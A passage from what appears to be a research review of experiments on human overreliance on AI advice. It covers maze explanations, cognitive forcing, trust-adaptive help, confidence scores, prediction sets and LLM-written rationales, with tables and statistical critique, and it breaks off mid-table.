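Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five online experiments with 731 people. They chose mazes because mazes need no special knowledge and get harder as they get bigger. Participants had to find which of four exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in a pilot. Some participants also saw the AI's route coloured in on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the line could see the mistake. Participants practised with feedback, then did the test mazes without it.

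The table shows how each change affected overreliance. The effects are in the units of the statistical model, not percentage points, so their direction and intervals are more informative than their size.

| Change | Effect on overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Medium mazes (25×25) instead of easy ones (10×10), answer only | +3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Coloured route added, easy mazes | −0.16 | −2.17 to 1.68 |
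| Coloured route added, medium mazes | −0.92 | −2.08 to 0.31 |
| Coloured route added, hard mazes (50×50) | −1.74 | −2.76 to −0.89 |
| Coloured route instead of written directions, medium mazes | −1.63 | −2.78 to −0.56 |
| Coloured route instead of written directions, hard mazes | −1.63 | −2.57 to −0.69 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze, hard mazes | −0.93 | −1.46 to −0.41 |

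People who saw only the AI's answer accepted more wrong exits on medium mazes than on easy ones. The coloured route made no detectable difference on easy mazes, which people could solve without it, but on hard mazes it clearly reduced overreliance and also made people more accurate. The route seems to have helped them tell right exits from wrong ones. The AI was right four times out of five, so if people had only become more suspicious, they would probably have rejected right exits and become less accurate.

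Written directions ("left, up, right...") describe the same route, but the reader has to trace each step through the maze. People who saw the directions overrelied on the AI as much as people who saw only its answer.

In a small exploratory experiment, the AI's route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit, but they saw only about 45 wrong answers in total, so the true rate of accepting wrong exits could still be several per cent. The result is also less impressive because the colour change effectively marked the AI's mistake for them. A program that can detect where its route crosses a wall could correct the route instead.

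Raising the bonus fiftyfold also helped, but less than the coloured route, an easy-to-check explanation that had an effect of −2.47 in the same experiment (interval −3.36 to −1.72).

The last experiment measured how much people valued an explanation. Seventy-six participants chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's answer, for 100 credits, and solving one with an explanation as well, for fewer credits. The offer for the explained maze fell each time they took it and rose each time they refused it. The explanation's value was the number of credits they were finally willing to give up for it. A coloured route was worth about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 credits (roughly 2 cents) more than written directions. People evidently notice how much effort an explanation saves, but they might also pay for one that only makes them feel safer accepting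 the answer.

### Explanations that allow a check

The coloured route is an unusual explanation because people can use it to check the AI's answer. If they can follow it to the exit without meeting a wall, the answer is right, even if they don't know how the AI found it. The coloured words in a hotel review don't allow such a check because they show only which words most influenced the verdict. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have argued that explanations in general are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer.

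Making a feature attribution easier to read therefore may not make the answer easier to verify. For many decisions, no explanation could do that. When a bank decides on a loan, nobody can yet know whether the applicant will repay it, so a loan officer can only check whether the reasons are sensible.

The cost-benefit account also has a weakness, because it can explain almost any result after the fact. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in Bansal and colleagues' experiments because judging reviews was too easy and the arguments about law-school questions were too hard to follow. Both suggestions are plausible, but they are guesses, since the experiments were not designed to measure effort. The credit method would allow a stricter test. Researchers could first measure how much people would give up for an explanation, then use that to predict where overreliance will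 decrease.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing leaves checking as hard as it was but makes accepting less convenient. In medicine, checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve a similar purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely study each explanation, and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. They designed three interfaces to interrupt this habit:

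- *Answer first:* people chose before and after seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation, as in the hotel-review experiment.
- *Wait:* people saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- *Ask:* the suggestion stayed hidden until people clicked a button to see it.

The 199 people in the analysis looked at photographs of meals. For each meal they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another. It explained its suggestions by listing how much carbohydrate each substitute would save and how similar it would taste. Buçinca and colleagues compared the three forcing designs, taken together, with two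 ordinary displays. One gave the explanation straight away, and the other also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure.

| Finding the right ingredient | No AI | Ordinary displays | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The fall in overreliance from 64% to 48% is statistically significant. For the whole decision, including the substitute, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people using it did much worse than people who had no AI, even with forcing. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not establish which works best.

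Overall accuracy hardly changed, because losses on the AI's right answers offset gains on its wrong ones. The table implies that, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient in about 72% of meals with ordinary displays and 67% with forcing. Combined with the acceptance rates for wrong answers, these figures give a *d′* of about 0.22 without forcing and 0.49 with it. Forcing thus made people more reluctant to accept advice and somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, though both *d′* values are rough.

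On the same figures, forcing lowered accuracy by 5 points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 points when the AI was wrong. It would therefore lower people's overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 80% of the time. The case for forcing is strongest where the AI errs often or where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). On average, they also rated the forcing designs slightly lower for trust and preference, but not significantly. The more people liked and trusted an interface, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

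Buçinca and colleagues also compared participants above and below the median score for need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers, though the second change could be chance. They warn that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups. But when the task was only to find the right ingredient, the groups gained about equally (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). Also, a significant gain in one group but not the other is weak evidence that the gains differ. High scorers trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while low scorers' ratings hardly changed.

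### Why later tests disagree

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to predict whether each of fifteen university students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was wrong about four of the students. Half of the participants saw its prediction straight away, and half made their own choice first. Answering first increased overreliance, raising the estimated odds of ending up with the AI's wrong answer by a factor of about 1.6 (p = 0.001). Agreement with the AI over all cases also rose a little (p = 0.06), which suggests that people became more willing to accept its answers in general. Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance.

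Part of the conflict may come from how overreliance is measured. With only two possible answers, everyone who gets a case wrong when the AI is wrong counts as overrelying, even if the mistake was their own. People's first answers were right only 67% of the time, so this must have happened often. When the AI makes the same mistake as a person, it may also seem to confirm that person's answer. In the meal task, with about ten ingredients to choose from, people's own mistakes matched the AI's less often.

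The tasks also differ in how much further thought can help. Someone who looks at a photograph again may notice the potatoes that the AI missed, but thinking longer won't show whether a second-year student will graduate. If an answer can't be verified, a step that makes people think longer may not help them catch errors. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's advice afterwards, the reverse of what cognitive forcing is meant to achieve.

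Differences in design matter too. Buçinca and colleagues pooled three kinds of forcing, while Spillner and colleagues tested only one and showed all their participants the same four wrong answers. A different four might have given a different result. Statistical power is a less likely reason for the disagreement, because the larger study found a clear effect in the opposite direction. Pay probably isn't the reason either, since neither experiment rewarded most participants for accuracy.

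Other experiments give little sign that answering first helps people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people made decisions about meals for diabetics, first alone and then with an AI. They abandoned right answers when the AI was wrong (94 of 203, or 46%) about as often as they corrected wrong answers when it was right (200 of 481, or 42%). Later steps in which the AI asked them questions, or they entered their own confidence, did not significantly improve accuracy, though with 18 people in each group only a large effect would have shown up. Spillner and colleagues also cite an experiment in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, but lower agreement alone doesn't show that they were better at spotting its errors.

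Forcing also takes time. In the study of students, those who answered first took 16.4 minutes on average and the others took 13.8, a difference of about ten seconds per case. At a hundred cases a day, that adds about 17 minutes, and a 30-second wait per case would add 50. People may also learn to click through a step that comes with every case, which is a concern with the approval prompts that AI agents show before they act.

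### Help that depends on the user's trust

If forcing takes time on every case and loses some right answers, it makes sense to use it only when people are likely to go wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) used people's trust in the AI as the signal of when that is. Participants made thirty decisions each. For each decision, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again, learned which answers had been right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. One group answered school science questions, and a group of doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions.

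The trust ratings predicted what people did next. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore gave different help at each extreme:

- When trust was below 5, the AI added three or four sentences in support of its answer, and people had to wait 15 seconds before deciding.
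- When trust was above 8, it added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong, which makes the text a kind of two-sided explanation.
- In a separate experiment, people whose trust was above 8 simply had to pause for ten seconds after seeing the answer.

Supporting explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38% when trust was low, and the widely quoted 38% is the top of that range. Reasons against the answer reduced it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. Inappropriate reliance here is the share of wrong advice that people accepted plus the share of right advice that they rejected, counting only cases in which they had first disagreed with the AI. Someone who switches at random scores 100% on average, however often they switch, so a fall in the total is evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, and not just more or less willing to accept advice.

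The ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced inappropriate reliance, but a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking", shown when trust was low, did not. Explanations shown on every case helped less than those shown only when trust was low or high, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the science questions. At moments of low or high trust, people who received adapted help got 67.8% of the disputed questions right, compared with 58.4% for people who did not. Their rate of inappropriate reliance was also lower, at 68.2% compared with 83.5%.

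These results come from groups of only 20 to 30 people. The largest gains were measured only at moments when people reported low or high trust, and the gains across all disagreements were smaller. The help may have changed who reported such trust and when, so the groups may not be strictly comparable at those moments. A few people with extreme views could also account for many of those moments.

The set-up was also favourable because people learned after every decision whether the AI had been right, which ordinary users seldom do. An assistant would have to estimate how much its user trusts it, and when Srinivasan and Thomason tried to do this from the history of each session, their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported. An assistant that raises doubts whenever trust is high would raise them even with users who trust it because it is usually right.

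## Experiments with confidence scores and other displays of uncertainty

An AI assistant can show a confidence score with each answer even without an estimate of how much the user trusts it. Most AI models already calculate a probability for every answer, so showing a score takes little extra work. If the scores are calibrated, people could accept the answers with high scores and think harder about the rest.

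### Better-matched reliance without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested confidence scores with 72 online participants, who judged from eight facts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. To make up for the participants' lack of experience, the screen showed beside each fact how many people in ten with that attribute earned that much. Participants practised on twenty cases and then judged forty more. Each time, they gave an answer, chose between it and the AI's, and then learned the correct answer. Half also saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the AI was right about similar people.

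The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence, from 50–60% to 90–100%, to include many doubtful ones. This lowered the AI's accuracy from 84% to 75%. People working without the AI got 65% right.

The scores changed which answers people accepted. Without scores, people sided with the AI about equally often at every level of confidence. With scores, they sided with it clearly more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemingly less often when it was below 60%. The same happened among participants who could use the AI only by handing it the decision without seeing its answer. Nine other people saw SHAP bars instead of scores, and their reliance did not vary with the AI's confidence.

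Yet the scores did not make people's final decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found a likely reason. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, who did worse than the AI in every band, so people who doubted a low-confidence answer had no better answer to replace it with. In the high-confidence cases, people mostly agreed with the AI already, so greater trust changed few decisions. This is like the version of the green and amber example in which the amber answers are less reliable than the green ones but still better than the user's own.

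The confidence scores could also have improved accuracy only slightly. A calibrated model is right about 55% of the time in its lowest confidence band, which held eight of the forty cases. Someone who decided those eight without the model's help and got 65% of them right would, on average, get less than one more case right than by following the model. An experiment of this size could not reliably detect such a gain.

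Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores may improve decisions when the person has knowledge that makes up for the AI's errors. A doctor who has examined a patient, for example, has information that a program cannot get from the scan. The researchers leave this hypothesis to future experiments. They tried to give some participants such an advantage, but it may have been too weak to test the hypothesis. Half of the participants knew that their AI lacked the most important fact, marital status, but this made no difference to how much they relied on it. Without marital status, the AI lost only one percentage point of accuracy, so the fact gave participants very little that the AI could not infer from the other seven facts.

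Chen and colleagues found a more favourable result in a diabetes experiment. The 18 people who saw the AI's confidence beside their own became significantly more accurate (p = 0.004), though their trust in the system did not rise. The evidence is weak, because the groups were small and the paper lists one of its other displays both as raising accuracy and as not raising it.

### Why a calibrated score may not suit its user

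*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that even a perfectly calibrated score can prevent good decisions when the person knows something that the AI does not. Calibration holds only on average, so among all the cases with a score of 40%, the ones the person feels sure about may turn out positive far more often than the others.

A sensible doctor should not become less inclined to treat a patient because the AI gives a higher score for treatment helping, or because she is more confident herself that it will help. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that in some situations everyone who follows this rule makes avoidable mistakes, even though the AI's scores are calibrated and the doctor's own confidence rises with the true chance that treatment will help.

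An example with 60 patients illustrates one of their constructions. A doctor must decide whether to treat each patient, and treating someone needlessly is as bad as failing to treat someone who would benefit. The table shows how many patients in each group of ten would benefit.

| Doctor's own confidence that treatment will help | AI's score 40% | AI's score 50% | AI's score 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
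| Low | 2 of 10 | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | no patients |
| High | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated. Of the 30 patients with a score of 40%, for example, 12 would benefit. The doctor's judgement is also sound, since the share of patients who would benefit rises with her confidence, from 20% to 50% to 60%. If she used only her own confidence or only the AI's score, she would decide 36 of the 60 cases correctly.

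The best policy is to treat only the three groups in which eight patients would benefit, which gives 48 correct decisions. But when the doctor is highly confident, this means treating patients with a score of 40% and not those with a score of 50%, a rule that a doctor is unlikely to guess. A doctor who never takes a higher score as a reason not to treat can make at most 42 correct decisions.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call scores *aligned* with a user if this conflict does not arise. With aligned scores, if both the user's confidence and the AI's score are at least as high in one case as in another, the true chance is at least as high too. One way to align scores is to calibrate them separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the AI would then give every patient a score of either 20% or 80%, and a doctor who treated those with 80% would get all 48 right. This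 method requires the system to ask for the user's confidence before it shows a score, and to have a record of outcomes for users at each level of confidence.

The tables in their proof are extreme by design, so they don't show how often real scores behave this way. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for violations of alignment in existing data from 471 people who judged the period of paintings, sarcasm in online comments, the city shown in a photograph, and a person's income, each with advice from an AI. The scores were well aligned on the photographs of cities and badly aligned on incomes. People with the AI ranked the possible answers better than the AI did on cities, but worse on the other three tasks. The tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers urge caution in concluding that alignment explains the results.

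In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then ran an experiment in which they could control alignment. Players guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They saw 21 of the cards, made a guess, saw the AI's calibrated confidence that the card was red, and could change their guess. To lower alignment, the game showed players a misleading selection of cards. If the pile held fewer red cards than the AI's score implied, players tended to see too many reds, and if it held more, they tended to see too few.

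When players' first guess was not the best one, the groups with better alignment ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. Those groups also saw different cards, so it is hard to separate the effect of alignment from the effect of the cards. A fourth group provides the fairest test. It saw the same misleading cards as the badly aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the scores for each level of player confidence. Recalibration cut the largest misalignment from 0.20 to 0.12 and improved final guesses by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this improvement was much firmer for players whose first guess was already the best one than for those who needed correcting. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect larger gains from more calibration data.

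### Scores adjusted on purpose

A calibrated score may not suit its user, so a designer might try distorting it. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used the same four kinds of task. Participants placed a pointer on a scale between two answers, saw the advice as a marker on the scale, and could then move their pointer. The advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, not the output of an AI model, and it was right about 80% of the time.

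With undistorted advice, people's accuracy rose from between 64% and 73%, depending on the task, to between 74% and 77%. They would have done better still by copying the advice, but in about half of the cases they left their pointer where it was. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict whether a person would move the pointer and how far. They then searched for the distortion that, according to these predictions, would lead to the best final answers. If *p* is the original confidence in the recommended answer, the shown confidence is

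1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*αL* + *β*)), where *L* = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, the confidence scores don't change. If *β* is instead 1, a value chosen here for illustration, 60% becomes 80% and 80% becomes 92%. The recommended answer and the ranking of answers by confidence stay the same.

Across the four tasks, exaggerated scores improved people's final answers, which the researchers judged by accuracy and confidence. An ideal user who knew the formula for exaggerating the scores could reverse it and would gain nothing. The exaggeration therefore works by getting people to listen more to the advice, which helped here because the advice was better than their own answers.

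The most obvious objection is that the display deceives people. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept this, and say their methods are not suitable for practical use at present. The deception would also be hard to maintain. Their participants never learned whether individual answers were right, but regular users would eventually notice that answers shown with 92% confidence are wrong one time in five, and might then stop believing any score. The distortion also depends on a model of how people respond to advice. Users who already accept most of the AI's suggestions don't need inflated scores, and people may respond differently once the scores change.

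*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compares people who used overconfident, underconfident and well-calibrated AI. Overconfident scores led people to accept more wrong advice, and underconfident scores led them to reject more right advice. Both kinds of miscalibration reduced how much accuracy people gained from the AI. In one experiment, overconfidence reduced the gain by an estimated 4.7 on the scale of the statistical model (95% interval 1.4 to 7.9). But the analysis also found an opposing effect, in which overconfidence raised accuracy through the rate at which people adopted the AI's answers, so the net effect of overconfidence depends on which effect is larger.

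Understated AI confidence can also be useful. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. They first judged 100 images and learned the correct answer after each, then practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and finally judged 120 new images without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy, another saw well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the AI's verdict.

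| AI output shown during practice | Calibration error before | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 | −0.020 |
| Well-calibrated probabilities | 0.062 | no credible change |
| Verdict only | 0.067 | no credible change |

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probabilities people state and how often they turn out to be right. A fall from 0.063 to about 0.041 means the typical gap shrank from roughly 25 percentage points to 20. Almost half of the novices' early answers were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher, which was far more certain than their accuracy of about 70% justified. The cautious AI led them to give fewer extreme answers. A well-calibrated AI that is right 94% of the time must be nearly certain most of the time, so its confidence is a poor example for a beginner to follow.

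All three groups became about three percentage points more accurate, and the cautious scores did not clearly improve people's ability to tell cancerous cells from healthy ones any further. People seem mostly to have lowered their confidence in all their judgments. Still, someone who knows how often they are wrong can better decide when to take advice. The best way to distort scores therefore depends on the aim. Vodrahalli and colleagues exaggerated the scores to improve decisions made with the advice, while the novices learned from scores that were too low.

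The experiment also found no credible difference between showing a probability and showing only a verdict, as long as the probabilities were well calibrated. Zhang and colleagues chose to write "out of 10" because earlier work suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. No group saw percentages, so the results cannot show whether the wording helped.

### Lists of possible answers

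A prediction set shows uncertainty by its length. Designers usually build these sets with conformal prediction, which needs only a batch of past cases with known answers. Suppose there are 99 photographs of birds, and the target is that 90% of sets contain the right species. The designer takes the probability the AI gave to the correct species in each photograph and sorts these figures from highest to lowest. The 90th figure becomes the cut-off. If it is 15%, each new set contains every species the AI rates at 15% or more. A photograph rated 70% heron, 20% egret and 6% crane yields the set "heron, egret", and one rated 97% heron yields "heron" alone.

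The calculation takes the 90th of 99 figures because a new photograph is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the old ones, and in 90 of them its correct species meets the cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the AI's probabilities are badly calibrated, but it requires the new photographs to resemble the old ones. It also applies only to the average over all sets, so sets with one species might include the correct one 95% of the time, and longer sets much less often.

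Whether a set helps also depends on what the person knows. Suppose an AI's first choice is right in 80 of 100 cases. In 60 cases the set has one answer, which is right 57 times. In the other 40 it has two answers, and one of them is right 33 times, so 90 of the 100 sets contain the right answer. The AI's first choice is right in 23 of those 40 cases. A person who must pick from the set beats the AI only by choosing correctly in more than 23 of the 33 cases that include the right answer, or about 70%. Someone who knows the subject well will do that, but someone who guesses would do better with the AI's single answer.

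For numerical estimates, the equivalent of a confidence score is an interval. If an AI's past house valuations were within €30,000 of the price 90% of the time, the designer can display each new valuation as plus or minus €30,000. An interval of constant width shows people how accurate the AI is in general. It has to be wider for unusual houses to show which valuations to doubt.

### Agreement as a sign of certainty

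A designer can ask a language model for a confidence score, or repeat the question and see whether the answers agree. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 99 trivia questions with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. When one right and one wrong answer from the same model were picked at random, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 96% of the time for DeepSeek and 94% for Claude. When agreement across three further attempts was used instead, the figures were 77% and 79%.

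Agreement did worse partly because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. All three further attempts agreed with the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Stated confidence has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning, confidence moved from one side of 80% to the other for between 4% and 9% of answers. A rule such as "check everything below 80%" would therefore flag different answers depending on the prompt. These figures are rough because each model made so few errors, and the study did not involve users.

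Mishra and colleagues studied how people interpret agreement between AI responses in an experiment with used-car listings. They sent each listing to the language model GPT-5.1 three times, once with the photographs, once with the specifications and once with both. The third response was the advice, and some participants also saw the first two. The table gives the averages and the *d′* calculated from them.

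| Display | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 69.8% | 41.9% | 0.31 |
| With separate assessments | 74.7% | 35.8% | 0.30 |
| Without written explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% | 0.27 |
| With written explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% | 0.35 |

The first two rows and the last two group the same participants in different ways. Separate assessments made people more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong, but did not change how well they told the two apart (*d′*). Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice by about as much as separate assessments did, and the small drop in overriding wrong advice could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The slight rise in *d′* with explanations is just as uncertain, because the analysis found no significant difference between their effects on right and wrong advice.

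The effect came from the listings on which the two assessments agreed. For those listings, people shown both assessments overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw only the overall advice. When the assessments disagreed, the rates were 46.7% and 46.2%, so seeing the conflict did not make people more likely to override wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues suggest that people treated the two assessments as independent, though both came from the same model and could share its errors. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on an AI's opinion, right or wrong, when a second AI opinion contradicted it.

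One possible remedy is to show the separate assessments only when they conflict. This would remove the false reassurance, but it would not by itself make people act on a conflict. The experiment also gave disagreement little chance to work as a warning, because the researchers had made sure that it did not predict errors. In ordinary use, a system may well be wrong more often when its parts disagree. Participants never learned which advice was right, so they could not have discovered such a link even if it had existed.

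## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Language models write explanations so easily that users get one with almost every answer. A model usually adds supporting details when it answers a factual question and shows its steps when it solves a math problem. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, think this behavior probably comes from training, because developers tune models to people's preferences and people tend to prefer longer responses.

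A model may write its rationale together with the answer, or another model may write one afterwards. Reasoning traces, which come before the answer, can be too long for anyone to read. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ReTrace*, cite a small reasoning model whose traces for mathematical questions average more than 15,000 tokens (word fragments). A trace summary condenses a trace into a few sentences or paragraphs. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries instead of the traces. Readers often take a trace or its summary as a record of how the model reached its answer, but neither is necessarily a faithful one.

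### Rationales and reliance

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. They looked for sources to check the details, and contradictions made them doubt the program. The researchers then tested these features in an experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Each response gave a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources.

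| Added to the answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Sources | Rose, but less than with explanations | Fell |
| Explanation that contradicts itself | Not tested | Lower than with no explanation |

The last row is the weakest evidence. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, which occurred in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, and those three answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Explanations and sources also made people more confident and less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question.

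If explanations increase reliance because language models write persuasively, a plainer style should do less harm. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* with 320 participants, who predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation that the model had been asked to write neutrally, persuasively or extremely persuasively. The text appeared word by word to discourage skimming, and participants learned after each of their twenty cases whether they had been right.

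The neutral explanations increased reliance the most. People who saw them followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.03). The effect of the moderately persuasive ones was borderline, and the extreme ones had less effect, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44).

Extra reliance did not improve accuracy, possibly because the expected gain was small. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. If an explanation leads people to accept five more answers in a hundred at random, they get about 3.5 more cases right and 1.5 more wrong, a net gain of two. An experiment with 80 people per group would probably miss a gain that small. An exploratory analysis also suggests that the extra reliance was worse than random. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right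 ones, and in some groups more, so people with explanations seemed less able to tell the two apart.

Marusich and colleagues also cite a study by Martens and colleagues (2025), in which a language model turned SHAP numbers into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the numbers alone in 93% of cases. The stories also helped them understand the model's reasoning much better, but did not change how often they agreed with its decisions.

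### Screening proposals for a health competition

Most of these participants were laypeople working on invented or historical cases. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 other screeners evaluated 48 real submissions to a 2024 competition on health equity. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission. Screeners worked without AI, with only the recommendation, or with the recommendation and a rationale. They made 3,002 evaluations, about 13 each, according to a seminar announcement from UMass.

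The researchers compared the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that they concluded recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, even though screeners followed the ones with rationales more often. The rationales had the most influence when GPT-4 recommended rejection, and screeners turned down more projects that the panel would have advanced. The researchers think people read the persuasive text instead of checking the submission themselves.

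The study's design may have contributed to this asymmetry. GPT-4 had to name the criteria that a failing submission did not meet, so its explanations for rejecting projects may have been more specific than its explanations for passing them. "Wrong" here means different from the panel's judgment, and the panel can misjudge projects at such an early stage.

It is also uncertain whether recommendations with rationales are better than no AI. An earlier conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reported that both groups with AI outperformed the group without it. It said only that rationales may increase the rejection of promising unconventional projects.

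### Why the task matters

Cohen and colleagues found that rationales clearly helped people answer law-school-test questions. They gave 80 people ten questions each. On the visual puzzles, which other people solved, no display significantly improved accuracy over the AI's answer alone. The AI was right on six cases out of ten in both tasks. The table shows how often people agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often they found the right answer themselves when it was wrong.

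| Task and display | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Law-school questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Law-school questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Law-school questions, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Law-school questions, rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% |

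On the puzzles, people corrected the AI less than half as often with rationales as with the probabilities it gave each option, though the differences in correction between the displays just missed significance (p = .055). The two groups also saw different mistakes, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and the rationales, while another model, DCNet, supplied the answers shown with probabilities. Some mistakes are easier to spot than others, so the comparison is not quite fair.

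Participants could have used the probabilities better. Cohen and colleagues calculated that a program would have got 69.5% of the puzzles right by accepting the AI's answer whenever the AI's top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise keeping the participant's answer. Participants got 60.5% right.

People given rationales written by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% of the law-school questions right, compared with 55.5% for those given expert explanations, 48.5% for those given the answer alone and 47.0% for those given probabilities. Only the group with ChatGPT-5's rationales did better than the AI. Of its 24-point gain over the group given the answer alone, 16 points came from accepting right answers more often and 8 from correcting wrong ones more often. The rationales therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as making them accept more answers, though people still failed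 to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

The difference between the tasks may come from how hard the rationales are to check. A law-school question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of a rationale with the text. A rationale for a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, so the reader has to find them in the picture, as with the written directions in the maze experiments.

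This account does not explain why the experts' explanations helped so much less than ChatGPT-5's. The experts' explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study, where they had not helped overall either. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the gain from rationales is uncertain. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, probably because of a copying mistake, so it is unclear whether the difference in error correction is significant.

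### Reasoning traces and their summaries

Palod and colleagues tested whether the text a reasoning model produces helps people judge its answers to problems they could not easily solve themselves. They showed 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the full trace, a summary of it, a rationale that another model had written afterwards, or a two-sided explanation from that other model.

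Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and rationales persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. The last column of the table shows *d′* calculated from the group averages.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
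| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 |
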